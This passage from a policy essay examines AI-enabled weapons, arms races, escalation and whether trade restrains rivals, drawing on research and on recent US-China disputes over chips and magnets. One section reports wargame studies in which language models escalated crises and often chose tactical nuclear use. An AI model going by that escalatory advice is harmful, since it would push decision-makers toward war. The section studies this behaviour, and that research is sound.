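People also use the claim that countries are racing to argue against regulation. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead, and finds it in both the United States and China. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws, which supporters said was needed to avoid losing to China, but it never became law. Abiri doubts that moving faster produces much of a lead. The gap in performance between American and Chinese AI systems shrank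 from 9 to 2 per cent in 13 months, and a country that scrapped its safety rules to get ahead might lose its lead long before it had rebuilt them.

Abiri writes mostly about AI in general, and the companies that use the argument often want to avoid rules on chatbots rather than on drones. In the military, the corresponding problem is pressure to skip tests. Scharre gives the example of the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft with tilting rotors. Its managers were behind schedule and ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash in April 2000 that killed 19 people. The pressure came from a funding deadline rather than a foreign rival, so militaries can skip tests even without a race. Scharre argues that a race gives them another reason to do so, and he wants officials to stop claiming that a race is under way.

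Talk of an arms race can bring one about only if it changes what people do. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, tested part of this in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). In earlier polls, which described no particular situation, most Americans did not approve of autonomous weapons. Horowitz ran two survey experiments that described different circumstances to different groups. People who read that other countries or armed groups were developing the weapons were significantly more willing to have the United States develop them. They were also much more willing to have the weapons used when this would protect American troops.

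A government could therefore win support for its own programme by announcing that rivals have one, whether or not this is true. If a rival government does the same, each can cite the other's programme to justify its own. But Americans gave these answers about imaginary situations, years before drones filled the news from Ukraine, and voters rarely decide what an army buys. In a 2024 experiment, again with Americans, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka found that attitudes also shifted considerably with beliefs about whether autonomous weapons make more mistakes than weapons under human control. A few bad accidents might undo much of the support that fear of China had created.

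Talk of a race has had mixed results in Washington. Hegseth used it to set deadlines and justify waiving requirements inside his own department, where he could give orders, but it did not persuade Congress to provide $350 billion. Softer language might do little to calm Beijing, because Chinese officers can read American budgets and watch what the drones do in other countries' wars. Still, they would have less reason to assume the worst if Washington stopped saying it had to win.

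## Whether the weapons make war more likely

Supporters of a ban fear that an arms race would end in war, while supporters of building the weapons expect them to prevent war. A drafter of the 2015 open letter, defending it in Defense One, wrote that arms races make disputes between rivals more common and more likely to escalate. AI could add to the danger in four ways. A government that risks only machines may use force more readily. Automated weapons may return fire before anyone can stop them. Weapons rushed into service may attack something by mistake. And a side that could lose its aircraft and radars in the first minutes of a war has a reason to strike first.

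No two great powers have fought each other with these weapons, so the evidence comes from older arms races, wargames and simulations.

### What past arms races led to

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, examined 99 serious disputes between major powers and found that those that followed an arms race usually ended in war. Critics pointed out that Wallace had not published his measure of arms races and that other scholars could not reproduce it. He also counted each pair of enemies in the world wars as a separate dispute, including the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, when the war had already lasted for years. Paul Diehl redid the analysis in 1983 and found that the difference in how often disputes led to war, with and without a preceding arms race, was small enough to be chance.

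Susan Sample (1997) went a long way towards settling the argument in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*. She tried different measures of arms races on different sets of disputes and found a link with war every time. Removing the disputed pairs from the world wars changed little. The last row shows one of her tests:

| | Became wars after an arms race | Became wars without one |
|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) |
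| Diehl | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) |
| Sample | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) |

If arms races made no difference, chance would produce a gap as large as Sample's about three times in 10,000. But that calculation treats every dispute as independent, and disputes within the same crisis are not. Newer data on 2,324 confrontations between long-standing rivals give similar rates, 21 per cent after a mutual build-up and 8 per cent otherwise. The measure of build-ups in those data is still provisional.

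In Sample's test, about three-quarters of the disputes that followed an arms race did not lead to war, and more than half the wars occurred without an arms race. Counting disputes can also miss cases where deterrence worked, because a rival too frightened to start a dispute never appears in the data. Gibler, Rider and Hutchison addressed this in 2005 by identifying arms races first and then looking at what followed. They found that arms races between strategic rivals from 1816 to 1993 raised the probability of both disputes and war, which is evidence against the claim that building weapons generally keeps the peace.

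It is harder to show that the arms races caused the wars. Two states that want the same territory have reason both to arm and to fight, so they might have fought even without an arms race. The United States and China, for example, already disagree about Taiwan, regardless of what they spend on drones. Arms races probably raise the risk of war, but these figures don't prove that they triple it.

### When a race is prudent

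Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, asks whether arming is a state's best way to protect itself. If it is, the state should arm even if war may follow, because the danger comes from its situation and restraint would leave it worse off. If it isn't, the race itself makes the state less safe. Glaser calls such races "suboptimal" and blames them on domestic pressures that distort policy. His cases include the German navy and army before 1914 and the Japanese navy between the wars. He concludes that nearly all the states he examined armed against their own interests.

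Elsewhere Glaser names three situations when a state that only wants security may be right to race: when attack has the advantage, when the state is declining and its adversary is rising, and when new technology makes obsolete the weapons in which it held a lead. The third describes the United States fairly well, since cheap drones threaten the aircraft carriers and crewed aircraft it has spent so much on. The second may also apply. Some American build-up therefore looks prudent.

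A state can still arm in the wrong way. The short-range drones that could defend Taiwan pass Glaser's test more easily than long-range ones, but neither kind passes if the Pentagon fields it before the software works. The right response also depends on the rival's motives. Glaser (2024) notes in *Fear Factor* that the standard advice is to deter a greedy state, but that a state arming out of insecurity calls for a more careful response.

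### Losing a drone and losing a crew

In June 2019 Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump prepared to strike back and then called off the attack, saying that killing an estimated 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He would probably have found it much harder to call off if a crew had died.

The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg tested this idea in wargames. National security professionals faced a crisis in which the enemy shot down a drone in some versions and a crewed aircraft in others. They escalated less over the drone, and a survey experiment supported the result. This is good evidence that uncrewed aircraft make it easier for a government to back down, but weaker evidence about the loss of hundreds of drones at once, or about a drone that has just killed someone.

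Researchers at RAND had wondered whether robots might one day destroy each other without anyone caring. In a wargame they ran, the fighting escalated until people in the scenario died. "It was a different game after that," the researcher Yuna Wong recalled in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020).

When losses are less serious, governments are also more tempted to use force. A government that expects a mild response may send its drones closer to a rival's coast, and more often. Whether the risk of war rises depends on which effect is larger. Kempkey and colleagues estimate the risk that smaller wars pull great powers into fighting each other by multiplying four things: how often such wars occur, how often great powers join on opposing sides, how often this creates pressure to escalate, and how often efforts to calm the crisis fail. If drones doubled how often great powers join on opposing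 sides and halved how often this creates pressure to escalate, the overall risk would not change, but nobody has good figures for either.

Kempkey and colleagues think it somewhat likely that proxy wars will become more dangerous in this way as AI advances. During the Cold War no proxy war led to direct war between the superpowers, but leaders had hours to decide and could quietly restrain the allies they armed. Autonomous weapons and faster decisions would give leaders less time and make allies harder to restrain. Kempkey and colleagues judge only the direction of the change, not its size, so the effect could be small.

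Drones may also be worse than crewed systems at deterring a first attack, which was one lesson RAND drew from its game. A likely reason is that an attacker who kills soldiers can expect their government to respond, but may be able to destroy a few drones without retaliation, which could make drones more tempting targets.

### When machines fire back

RAND set its game in a future in which China dominated its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and everyone had AI and autonomous systems. The researchers asked whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made the decisions. In the game it did, and the systems escalated in ways that the players did not expect and could not manage.

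Players also changed how much autonomy their weapons had in order to show resolve. Handing control to a machine signals that any attack will bring a response, whatever the humans would prefer. But a rival that can't see how much autonomy the weapons have may miss the signal. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding such signals, especially signs that the other side wants to stop.

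The game shows how an unwanted war might start, but one exploratory game can't show how often this would happen or whether the same players would have escalated without the machines. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* objects that researchers had explored the warnings about AI and escalation only through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, without testing them.

A CSIS experiment in early 2023 was closer to a proper test. Its 29 players each had at least ten years' experience in national security. They advised a fictional nuclear power, Green, whose ally had a maritime dispute with another nuclear power, Purple. CSIS had scripted Purple's moves so that the crisis kept getting worse. It randomly assigned the players to two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that it told only one group how advanced Purple's military AI was.

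In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly. More than 60 per cent of each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and economic measures, and no player relied on military force alone. The group left uncertain about AI wanted more diplomatic contact, so such uncertainty may sometimes encourage caution.

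But the experiment had about 15 players in each group, so it could have missed all but a large effect. It also tested whether people react differently when they don't know how good a rival's AI is. The players had no weapons that could fire before they had finished talking, so the result provides little evidence about the effects of machine speed. And CSIS itself concluded that not knowing how good a rival's AI is does make escalation more likely once fighting has begun.

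CSIS adds that software trained on past crises should seldom predict war, because wars are rare. But a military may make a warning system very sensitive, since missing a real attack could be disastrous. Suppose that one in 10,000 suspicious movements is a real attack, and that the system catches every attack but wrongly flags one harmless movement in 1,000. About ten of every 11 alarms would be false. A person with a few minutes could check an alarm before responding, but a weapon set to return fire immediately would fire in response to all 11.

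### Accidents and hurried testing

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, largely automated American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three people. These mistakes led to inquiries because the victims were on the same side, but mistakenly shooting down a rival's aircraft over the Taiwan Strait could lead to a battle.

Using many weapons makes accidents more likely even if each weapon is reliable. If a drone attacked the wrong target once in 100,000 flights, an army that made 10,000 flights a day, as Ukraine does, would have such an accident every ten days on average. Few of these accidents would involve another great power, but an army with less tested drones would have more of them.

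An army has its own reasons to test its weapons, since hitting the wrong targets also loses battles. Kempkey and colleagues therefore expect wars to lead armies to deploy unsafe AI mainly when safety greatly reduces speed or performance. Safety is likely to slow racing governments considerably, because testing takes time.

The rules that ships and aircraft follow to avoid collisions are ambiguous for uncrewed craft and sometimes don't apply to them. Breaking Defense (2024) reported on a tabletop game about this problem run by two American research institutions, the Center for a New American Security and the Hoover Institution. The experts who played concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones even if China refused to, or agreed and then ignored them. Predictable behaviour by one side still prevents some collisions. A government can therefore start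 reducing accidents without trusting its rival, which makes them easier to tackle than most of the other dangers.

### Crises played by language models

Governments may soon ask language models for advice in a crisis, and researchers have begun to test what the models would do. In 2024 Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, all now long out of date, play eight fictional nations that chose from a fixed list of actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. All five models escalated at times, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

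In 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London had much newer models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers against each other. The models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the 21 games. None ever chose to give way, though all-out nuclear attacks were rare.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026), of the American nuclear weapons laboratory Lawrence Livermore, expected similar results but did not get them at first. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers, Red and Blue, and let them set their own aims and write their own moves. The players carried out nuclear demonstrations but avoided war, and they still avoided it when Red received extra tactical nuclear weapons. League and Dawson then told Red to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and the players began using nuclear weapons.

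This suggests that much of the escalation may come from the goal a model is given rather than the model itself. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie had blamed the text that models learn from, which contains much more about coercion than about calming a crisis. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their games differed from Payne's in more than one way, so their results don't establish which explanation is right. But a real government would naturally tell its software to settle a dispute on favourable terms.

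None of these simulations reveals much about how presidents and generals would behave. A wargame normally produces data about people, as an essay in War on the Rocks points out, because the players bring their own beliefs, careers and tolerance for risk. Running one model a thousand times produces precise data about that model only. Models may also repeat history instead of reasoning about the case in front of them. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. But in one fictional crisis between an American carrier group and Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, models and human players gave broadly similar answers. Even so, the simulations are better evidence about the advice a leader might receive than about whether the leader would take it.

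### Whether deterrence holds

Nuclear weapons are the best reason to expect that AI-enabled weapons won't cause a great-power war. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that AI's effect depends fundamentally on second-strike forces, the weapons a country could still use to retaliate after a surprise attack. As long as those weapons would survive such an attack, a better drone fleet doesn't make it safe to attack a nuclear power. The paper also expects people to trust machines less blindly as they gain experience using them.

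Four RAND researchers reached a similar conclusion in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*. They take seriously the possibility that shifts in the balance of power could cause a war, but they consider war unlikely. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments are unlikely to let a machine decide to launch nuclear weapons, but warns that arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed could make people more likely to choose war.

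Deterrence works best against a deliberate, all-out attack. It is less effective against a clash that neither side expected to spread, such as one over a small island. Leaders who are confident that nobody wants a nuclear war may even take more risks in such a clash.

The pressure to strike first is most dangerous when it threatens nuclear warning systems. Modern armies rely on networks of satellites, radars and software to find targets, so each side would want to disable the other's network early in a fight and would fear losing its own. Some of the same satellites and radars also warn of nuclear attack. CSIS cautions that a country that lost them might think a nuclear strike was coming, and that an automated launch system like the Soviet Union's "dead hand" might respond. Players faced a version of this in the third round of the CSIS game, when Purple attacked Green's intelligence satellites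 and early-warning radars with conventional weapons. An American or Chinese commander could reduce the danger by not attacking the other side's nuclear warning systems, but only by knowing which ones they were.

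## Whether trade has kept rivals from arming and fighting

Nuclear weapons already give the great powers a strong reason not to fight each other. Supporters of trade and a ban want to add a commercial reason, and they expect countries with more to lose from a war to buy fewer weapons. Many researchers have found that two countries that trade a lot are somewhat less likely to fight, but there is much weaker evidence that trade reduces arming.

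### Trade and armed disputes

Wars between states are too rare for most statistical work, so researchers usually count militarized disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. In *Causes of Peace*, Oneal and Russett (2001) used data on nearly 10,000 pairs of states from 1885 to 1992. They report that when two states both depend heavily on trade with each other, they are 43 per cent less likely to have a dispute in a given year than a typical pair. For rivals with a 5 per cent chance of a dispute each year, that reduction would lower the chance of at least one dispute in ten years from about 40 to 25 per cent. Democracy also lowers the risk, but the United States can't rely on that with China or Russia, which aren't democracies.

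Peace also makes trade easier, so a link between the two doesn't show that trade prevents disputes. Oneal and Russett checked whether past trade helped to predict disputes after accounting for each pair of countries' history of disputes. It did, especially for disputes in which soldiers died. But traders who see a conflict coming may leave early, so trade could fall before a dispute without the fall causing it. Other researchers found that the effect of trade disappeared once they controlled for how long a pair had been at peace. Oneal and Russett object that trade helps to produce those years of peace, so this control hides part of trade's effect.

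Barbieri (1996), in *Economic Interdependence*, found almost the opposite for 1870 to 1938. Pairs of countries with low to moderate economic dependence had fewer disputes, but pairs with extensive dependence had more. Barbieri found no effect of trade on whether pairs went to war, but with only 14 wars in the data, the analysis could have missed all but a very large effect.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Barbieri measured dependence by a partner's share of a country's total trade, so a country that traded very little could count as highly dependent without having much to lose. Martin, Mayer and Thoenig (2008), in *Make Trade Not War?*, add that Barbieri did not control for distance. Countries close together trade more and also have more to quarrel about, which can make trade appear to cause disputes. Barbieri did allow for shared borders, which partly deals with this. Oneal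 and Russett replied to their critics in *Assessing the Liberal Peace with Alternative Specifications* (1999), using their own measures of dependence and distance and new estimates of unreported trade. They found stronger support for the calming effect of trade and no sign that lopsided trade increases conflict.

It was less clear why trade should reduce conflict. Schneider and Barbieri (1999) noted in *Globalization and Peace* that the latest formal models predicted a negligible effect, and one important model even predicted more conflict. One difficulty is that both sides fear a damaging war, so a government that expects its rival to give in rather than lose trade may demand more.

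The political scientist Erik Gartzke and two colleagues proposed an explanation based on investment. When a government that relies on foreign capital threatens to use force, investors may pull their money out. A government that is bluffing will be less willing to risk that loss, so its rival can learn something about its resolve from the threat before any fighting starts. They found that capital ties were linked to peace even after accounting for trade. But this works only if investors can withdraw their money freely. China restricts the movement of money across its borders, and Russia has lost most of its Western investment since 2022, so a threat from either would be a weaker signal of resolve.

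### Trade with a rival and trade with everyone else

Martin and colleagues treat a dispute as a negotiation in which each side knows its own prospects in a war better than its opponent does. Each has reason to exaggerate its prospects to win concessions, and the bluffing sometimes ends in war. If war would interrupt valuable trade between them, both sides have more reason to settle. But a country that can buy and sell elsewhere loses less by fighting, so trade with the rest of the world weakens its incentive to settle.

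They tested this on conflicts from 1950 to 2000, counting displays and uses of force as well as wars. A conflict cut trade between the two sides by more than 35 per cent, and it took about 17 years to recover, while their trade with other countries hardly changed. They then estimated the risk of conflict in 2000 for countries less than 1,000 km apart, and how it would have differed if trade, relative to GDP, had been at its 1970 level:

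| | Yearly chance of conflict |
|---|---|
| Trade as it was in 2000 | 4.46% |
| Trade between the two countries at its 1970 level | 4.81% |
| Trade with everyone else at its 1970 level | 3.41% |
| Both at their 1970 levels | 3.67% |

The growth of world trade therefore raised the risk by about a fifth, even though the median pair of countries had increased their trade with each other by 154 per cent relative to GDP and their trade with others by only 60 per cent. The effect was tiny for countries more than 2,000 km apart.

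The harmful effect of trade with others held up well in further tests, but the calming effect of trade between two rivals lost statistical significance when Martin and colleagues compared each pair only with itself over time. They attribute this to poor trade data for countries in conflict, and they may be right. But a government considering more trade with a particular rival needs to know what happens when a pair's trade changes, and the evidence on this is weak.

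Other researchers dispute the finding about trade with everyone else. A research brief from the Cato Institute mentions evidence that openness to the world makes conflict less likely, perhaps because customers in other countries prefer peaceful suppliers, so a state that goes to war risks losing their business as well as its enemy's. How much it loses depends on who the customers are. Russia lost most of its trade with the West after 2022, but China and India bought much more of its oil.

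The United States and China are much more than 2,000 km apart, so these averages are a poor guide to relations between them. But the argument about third countries may apply. In a summary for VoxEU, the researchers wrote that two countries that trade more with each other become more likely to have a conflict with a third. By that reasoning, trade between China and Russia could calm relations between them while making each more willing to risk a conflict with the United States. Cobden wanted free trade with everyone, but these results support, if anything, trade with the particular country one might fight.

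### Whether trade lowers military spending

Evidence that trade prevents disputes does not show that it prevents arms races. Thoenig (2024), in *Trade policy in the shadow of war*, shows that since 1960 trade has grown and military spending has shrunk as shares of world output, but cautions that this is only a correlation. The end of the Cold War made it easier both to shrink armies and to open markets, which could explain some of the pattern.

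In *Trade Costs, Conflicts, and Defense Spending*, Seitz, Tarasov and Zakharenko (2014) tried to estimate the effect of trade itself. In their model, a country that buys more from a rival becomes less likely to attack it, because a conflict would interrupt the imports. The rival can then spend less on defence, which makes it less threatening to other countries, and they cut their spending as well.

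They fitted the model to data on 181 countries from 1993 to 2001 and calculated what would have happened in 2001 if cheaper trade had raised American exports to Russia by one dollar. The United States would have cut its military spending by about 8 cents and Russia by about 1 cent, and total world military spending would have fallen by 12 cents. If the same ratio held today, another $10 billion of exports would save the Pentagon about $0.8 billion, less than 0.1% of a trillion-dollar budget.

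Even this modest result depends heavily on the model. Seitz and colleagues assume that governments choose their military budgets rationally in response to the risk of conflict, which leaves out any influence from arms makers looking for orders. In the model, trade restrains a country only to the extent that a conflict would interrupt that trade, and their estimate of how far a conflict cuts trade is very imprecise, with a standard error as large as the estimate.

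Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov (2020), in *Arming in the Global Economy*, suggest another way for trade to discourage arming. Suppose two countries both claim an oilfield. If one arms and takes a larger share, the other has fewer resources to produce exports, which become more expensive. If the first country buys those exports, the higher prices offset part of its gain. But if the two rivals sell the same goods to a friendly third country, taking resources from the other also weakens a competitor, so each has more reason to arm.

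Data from 67 countries between 1986 and 1999 roughly fit this theory. Among countries with rivals, those that could trade more cheaply with their rivals spent less on their armed forces, while those that could trade more cheaply with friendly countries spent more. In comparisons of each country with itself over time, the effect of trade with rivals was only marginally significant and the effect of trade with friendly countries was not significant. Cheaper trade also went with higher military spending in countries that had no rivals, which the theory doesn't explain.

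The influence may also run from arming to trade. Acemoglu and Yared (2010) report in *Political Limits to Globalization* that trade grew more slowly between 1988 and 2005 in countries whose military spending grew faster. A 10 per cent rise in military spending went with a fall of about 1.8 per cent in trade as a share of GDP. The link was stronger when they left out countries that had been at war, so it does not arise merely because wars interrupt trade. They suspect that nationalism explains the link, since a nationalist government may both build up its army and turn away from foreign trade.

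Acemoglu and Yared acknowledge that they can't show whether trade reduces arming or arming reduces trade. If trade reduces arming, Washington could slow a race by trading more with its rivals. But if nationalism drives both trade and arming, an offer of trade would do little to change a nationalist government's military plans. These researchers also measured total military spending or the number of soldiers, and a fleet of cheap drones would hardly show up in either.

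### Expecting the trade to last

Dale Copeland, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that a government's decision to fight depends on the trade it expects in the future, rather than the trade it has now. A dependent country that expects trade to continue has much to lose by fighting. If it expects its partners to cut it off, it expects to lose the trade even if it stays at peace, so it may prefer to fight while it still has supplies.

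Japan in 1941 is the standard example. It bought most of its oil from the United States, which froze Japanese assets that summer and in effect stopped the sales. Japan's navy had enough oil for perhaps two years, and in December Japan attacked, partly to seize the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. Trade had given the United States a powerful means of pressure, but using it helped to bring on the war. Garfinkel and colleagues describe a model by Roberto Bonfatti and Kevin O'Rourke in which a leading power can block imports that its rival needs to arm. The rival's growing dependence on those imports can affect whether it starts a pre-emptive war.

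Copeland's theory helps explain why the statistical findings conflict, since the same volume of trade can restrain one country and alarm another. But the theory is hard to test, because nobody can directly observe what leaders expect from trade, and after a war it is easy to conclude that the attacker must have been pessimistic about it.

The theory implies that trade helps sustain a ban only if a country expects to keep its trade by complying. Suppose Beijing sees only a one-in-five chance that Washington will keep trading with it even if it complies. Trade worth $100 billion a year would then restrain it about as much as $20 billion that it was sure to keep. Every tariff or embargo imposed for some other reason weakens that restraint further.

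### Britain and Germany before 1914

Britain and Germany traded heavily while they raced to build battleships. In 1913 Britain was Germany's biggest export market, and only India bought more from Britain than Germany did. London insurers covered many German merchant ships.

This trade did not stop the naval race. Dependence on trade was one reason for it, although Cobden had expected free trade to remove the motive for great navies. Britain's fleet guarded the ships that carried much of its food, and German admirals argued that their country's growing overseas trade needed protection too. The race slackened shortly before the war, mainly because Germany needed the money for its army.

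The case is less damaging to the claim that trade prevents war, because the war started between Austria-Hungary and Serbia, not between Britain and Germany. Britain joined after Germany had invaded Belgium. Austria-Hungary had tried to use trade against Serbia in 1906 by closing its border to Serbian livestock, in what became known as the Pig War. Serbia had been sending most of its exports to Austria-Hungary, but it found buyers elsewhere and afterwards had less to lose by defying its neighbour, as Martin and colleagues would predict.

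Copeland explains Germany's part in the war by its leaders' fears that rival empires would shut it out of markets and raw materials, and that Russia was growing too strong. Many historians put much more weight on the fear of Russia's army and railways, a fear Germany would have had even with secure markets. Britain also had no good way to use trade to restrain Germany in July 1914, because the German government was by then thinking mainly about Russia and France.

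The wider record is mixed. Thoenig notes that world trade grew in the late nineteenth century amid many armed conflicts, and that trade and conflict both declined between the world wars.

### Russian gas before 2022

West Germany started buying Soviet gas in the 1970s, and after the Cold War many German politicians hoped that trade would make Russia a more cooperative neighbour. Russia supplied about 45 per cent of the European Union's gas imports in 2021 and invaded Ukraine in February 2022.

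The gas trade tied Russia mainly to Germany and other customers, but the country in danger was Ukraine. Ukraine's trade with Russia shrank after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. Between 2012 and 2016, according to research that Thoenig cites, Russia's share of Ukrainian exports fell from 25.7 to 9.9 per cent, and its share of Ukrainian imports fell from 32.4 to 13.1 per cent. The decline left both countries with less trade to lose in a larger war, though it did not cause the conflict, which had already begun. Closer trade with Germany also made Russia less dependent on Ukraine, because the Nord Stream pipelines under the Baltic let Russia send gas to Germany without crossing Ukrainian territory.

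A purely economic calculation would not have shown the danger. Thoenig estimated that in 2018 Ukraine would have had to make concessions worth about 1 per cent of its consumption to avoid a full-scale war with Russia. For this estimate, Thoenig deliberately assumed that both governments cared only about economic costs. But Putin wanted control over Ukraine's future, which Ukrainians valued at far more than 1 per cent of their consumption.

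Dependence probably restrained Russia's customers more than it restrained Russia. After Russia seized Crimea, the European Union imposed sanctions but did not restrict gas imports, and the following year German companies joined a project to build a second Nord Stream pipeline. Moscow therefore had some reason to expect a mild response in 2022. Europe's response was much harsher, but it could not have deterred Moscow if Moscow did not expect it. Even then, Russian gas kept flowing through Ukraine to European buyers until the end of 2024.

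Russia has not invaded Germany or its other big customers in the European Union. Defenders of the trade can cite this, but most of those countries belong to NATO, which is a simpler explanation.

Politics has reshaped trade. The French Treasury calculates that, since 2010, America's military allies have increased their imports from one another by about 40 per cent and cut those from Russia's allies by 80 per cent, compared with trade involving countries in neither bloc. The split began in 2014 and sped up after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

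### How trade can feed a race

Russia's energy exports also helped pay for its army. Oil and gas brought in more than a third of the federal government's revenue in 2021, and the government had spent heavily on new weapons in the decade before the invasion.

Joanne Gowa and Edward Mansfield argued in 1993 that trade makes a country richer, and that its government can turn some of the new wealth into military power. A country benefits when trade strengthens an ally, but when it trades with a rival, it helps pay for forces it may have to fight. Gowa and Mansfield therefore expected states to trade more freely with their allies, and their data supported this. Oneal and Russett note that later researchers did not find the pattern consistently.

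The political scientist James Morrow argued that fear of a rival's gains should rarely prevent trade. An invented example shows why. Two economies are the same size, and each spends 3 per cent of GDP on its military. Trade makes the rival 5 per cent richer but the home country only 2 per cent richer. If both keep spending 3 per cent, the rival's military budget grows to 3.15 per cent of the original GDP and the home country's to 3.06 per cent. The home country can close the gap by spending another 0.09 per cent of that GDP, which is much less than the 2 per cent it gained from trade.

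This reassurance works for clothes or soybeans, but much less well for goods that directly improve a rival's weapons, because a small sale can bring a large military gain and money may not close the gap quickly. Trade in dual-use technology is therefore the most dangerous kind for a country that fears an arms race in AI-enabled weapons. Seitz and colleagues' model can't capture this because it keeps each country's GDP fixed when trade grows.

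Trade can also give one state power over another. In 2019 Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called this "weaponized interdependence". Much of the world economy runs through a few hubs, such as the banks that clear payments in dollars. A state that controls a hub can watch what passes through it or cut others off, as the United States did when it shut Iranian banks out of the dollar system. *De-risking Trade and Global Safety*, a set of conference slides by Mayer, Mejean and Thoenig, lists Russian gas and China's dispute with Lithuania among recent cases of trade used as a bargaining chip.

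Such pressure also drives countries to find alternatives. After the sanctions of 2014, Russia built its own payment system and moved much of its reserves out of dollars. Western governments still froze about $300 billion of its reserves in 2022, but the risk of losing them had not prevented the invasion of Ukraine. A government that fears being cut off from trade has reason to make its own electronics, motors and explosives, as the United States and China have tried to do with chips and rare earths. Factories built for this purpose would also help it keep producing drones in a long war.

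Less dependence protects a country against pressure, but it also reduces what the country would lose in a war. Mayer, Méjean and Thoenig (2025), in *The Fragmentation Paradox*, find that America's growing dependence on Chinese goods has made disputes with China more costly for the United States. Cutting that dependence could therefore help Washington in a dispute but also make escalation more likely. In VoxTalks' *The Safety Paradox*, Méjean estimates that a rise of 20 percentage points in American tariffs on China would increase the probability of war by 2 per cent. The estimate is small and comes from a model rather than from past wars between great powers, but it suggests that a country can't escape the dangers of trade simply by trading less.

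### When a country can make its own goods

Mike Treder's worry that countries able to make their own goods would have less reason for restraint also applies to the stag hunt described earlier. If automated factories cut the value of the trade at stake from 2 to less than 1, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma again, and trust would no longer help.

Automation might change what countries need from each other without ending that need. A robot factory still needs metals, energy and chips, and few countries have all of them. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Brian Tomasik doubted that countries with such factories would stop trading, but he allowed for one exception. The country with the best weapons might have a reason to attack everyone else before they caught up, and if it also had the best factories, it would have little trade to lose.

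## What trade between the United States and China has done for restraint so far

The United States and China still depend on each other for goods that go into AI-enabled weapons. In 2025 each threatened to cut the other off from some of these goods. They then agreed to a truce, and in 2026 they began talks about AI alongside their trade talks. The events of these two years are the closest thing to a real-world test of the trade-and-ban argument.

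### Chips, magnets and motors

America's leverage over China comes mainly from AI chips. American companies design the best ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. Companies use the restricted chips in data centres to train and run large models. The computer that recognises targets on board a drone is much smaller and cheaper, and it is hard to stop anyone from getting one.

China's leverage comes from materials and parts. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of metals used in very strong magnets, and makes a similar share of the magnets. These magnets are in every electric motor on a small drone and in the motors that move a missile's fins. China also produces nearly all the world's gallium, which is used in radars. Its factories make most small drones and most of the motors, batteries and flight controllers inside them.

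| Goods | Main supplier | How the supplier has restricted them |
|---|---|---|
| Powerful AI chips | United States | Licences for sales to China since 2022 |
| Gallium, germanium and antimony | China | Ban on sales to the United States from December 2024, later suspended for civilian buyers |
| Heavy rare earths and magnets | China | Licences since April 2025; wider controls announced that October, then suspended |
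| Drones and drone parts | China | Controls on some models and parts since 2023; sanctions on individual American makers |

In October 2024 Beijing imposed sanctions on Skydio, the largest American drone maker, which had sold drones to Taiwan's fire service. Skydio lost its only battery supplier and had to ration batteries to one per drone.

A magnet embargo would probably hurt American drone production less than it seems. If the magnets in a small drone weigh 20 grams, a million drones would need 20 tonnes, and China exported more than 50,000 tonnes of magnets in 2024. An army could stockpile enough for years. Carmakers use far more, and a few weeks after China began to require export licences in 2025, a magnet shortage closed a Ford plant for a week. Missiles and fighters are harder to protect than drones, because they need heat-resistant magnets made with heavy rare earths that hardly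 anyone outside China refines. Still, China has more leverage over the American economy than over the American military.

Washington is trying to end its dependence on China for rare earths and drones. In July 2025 the Pentagon agreed to become the largest shareholder in MP Materials, which runs America's only large rare-earth mine. From January 2027, Pentagon suppliers will need a waiver to use magnets containing rare earths mined or refined in China. The Pentagon already cannot buy Chinese drones, and in December 2025 American regulators stopped approving new foreign-made models even for civilians, though they later allowed some exceptions.

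### The dispute over the H200

In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a chip for training and running large AI models that was then a generation behind the company's best. The Commerce Department began reviewing applications case by case in January 2026. The rules barred buyers from using the chips for military purposes and limited China to at most half as many as Nvidia sold in the United States. The US government would take 25 per cent of the revenue from the sales.

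Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November 2026, argued that restrictions shut American companies out of a huge market and speed up China's efforts to make its own chips, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid*. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reports that he also thinks the restrictions could help the Chinese company Huawei build a protected market. On this view, a Chinese company that writes its software for Nvidia's chips will find it expensive to switch, so Washington can still threaten to cut off the supply. Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) agree that American pressure could speed up the move to domestic chips, though the newspaper is state-run and has an interest in discouraging controls.

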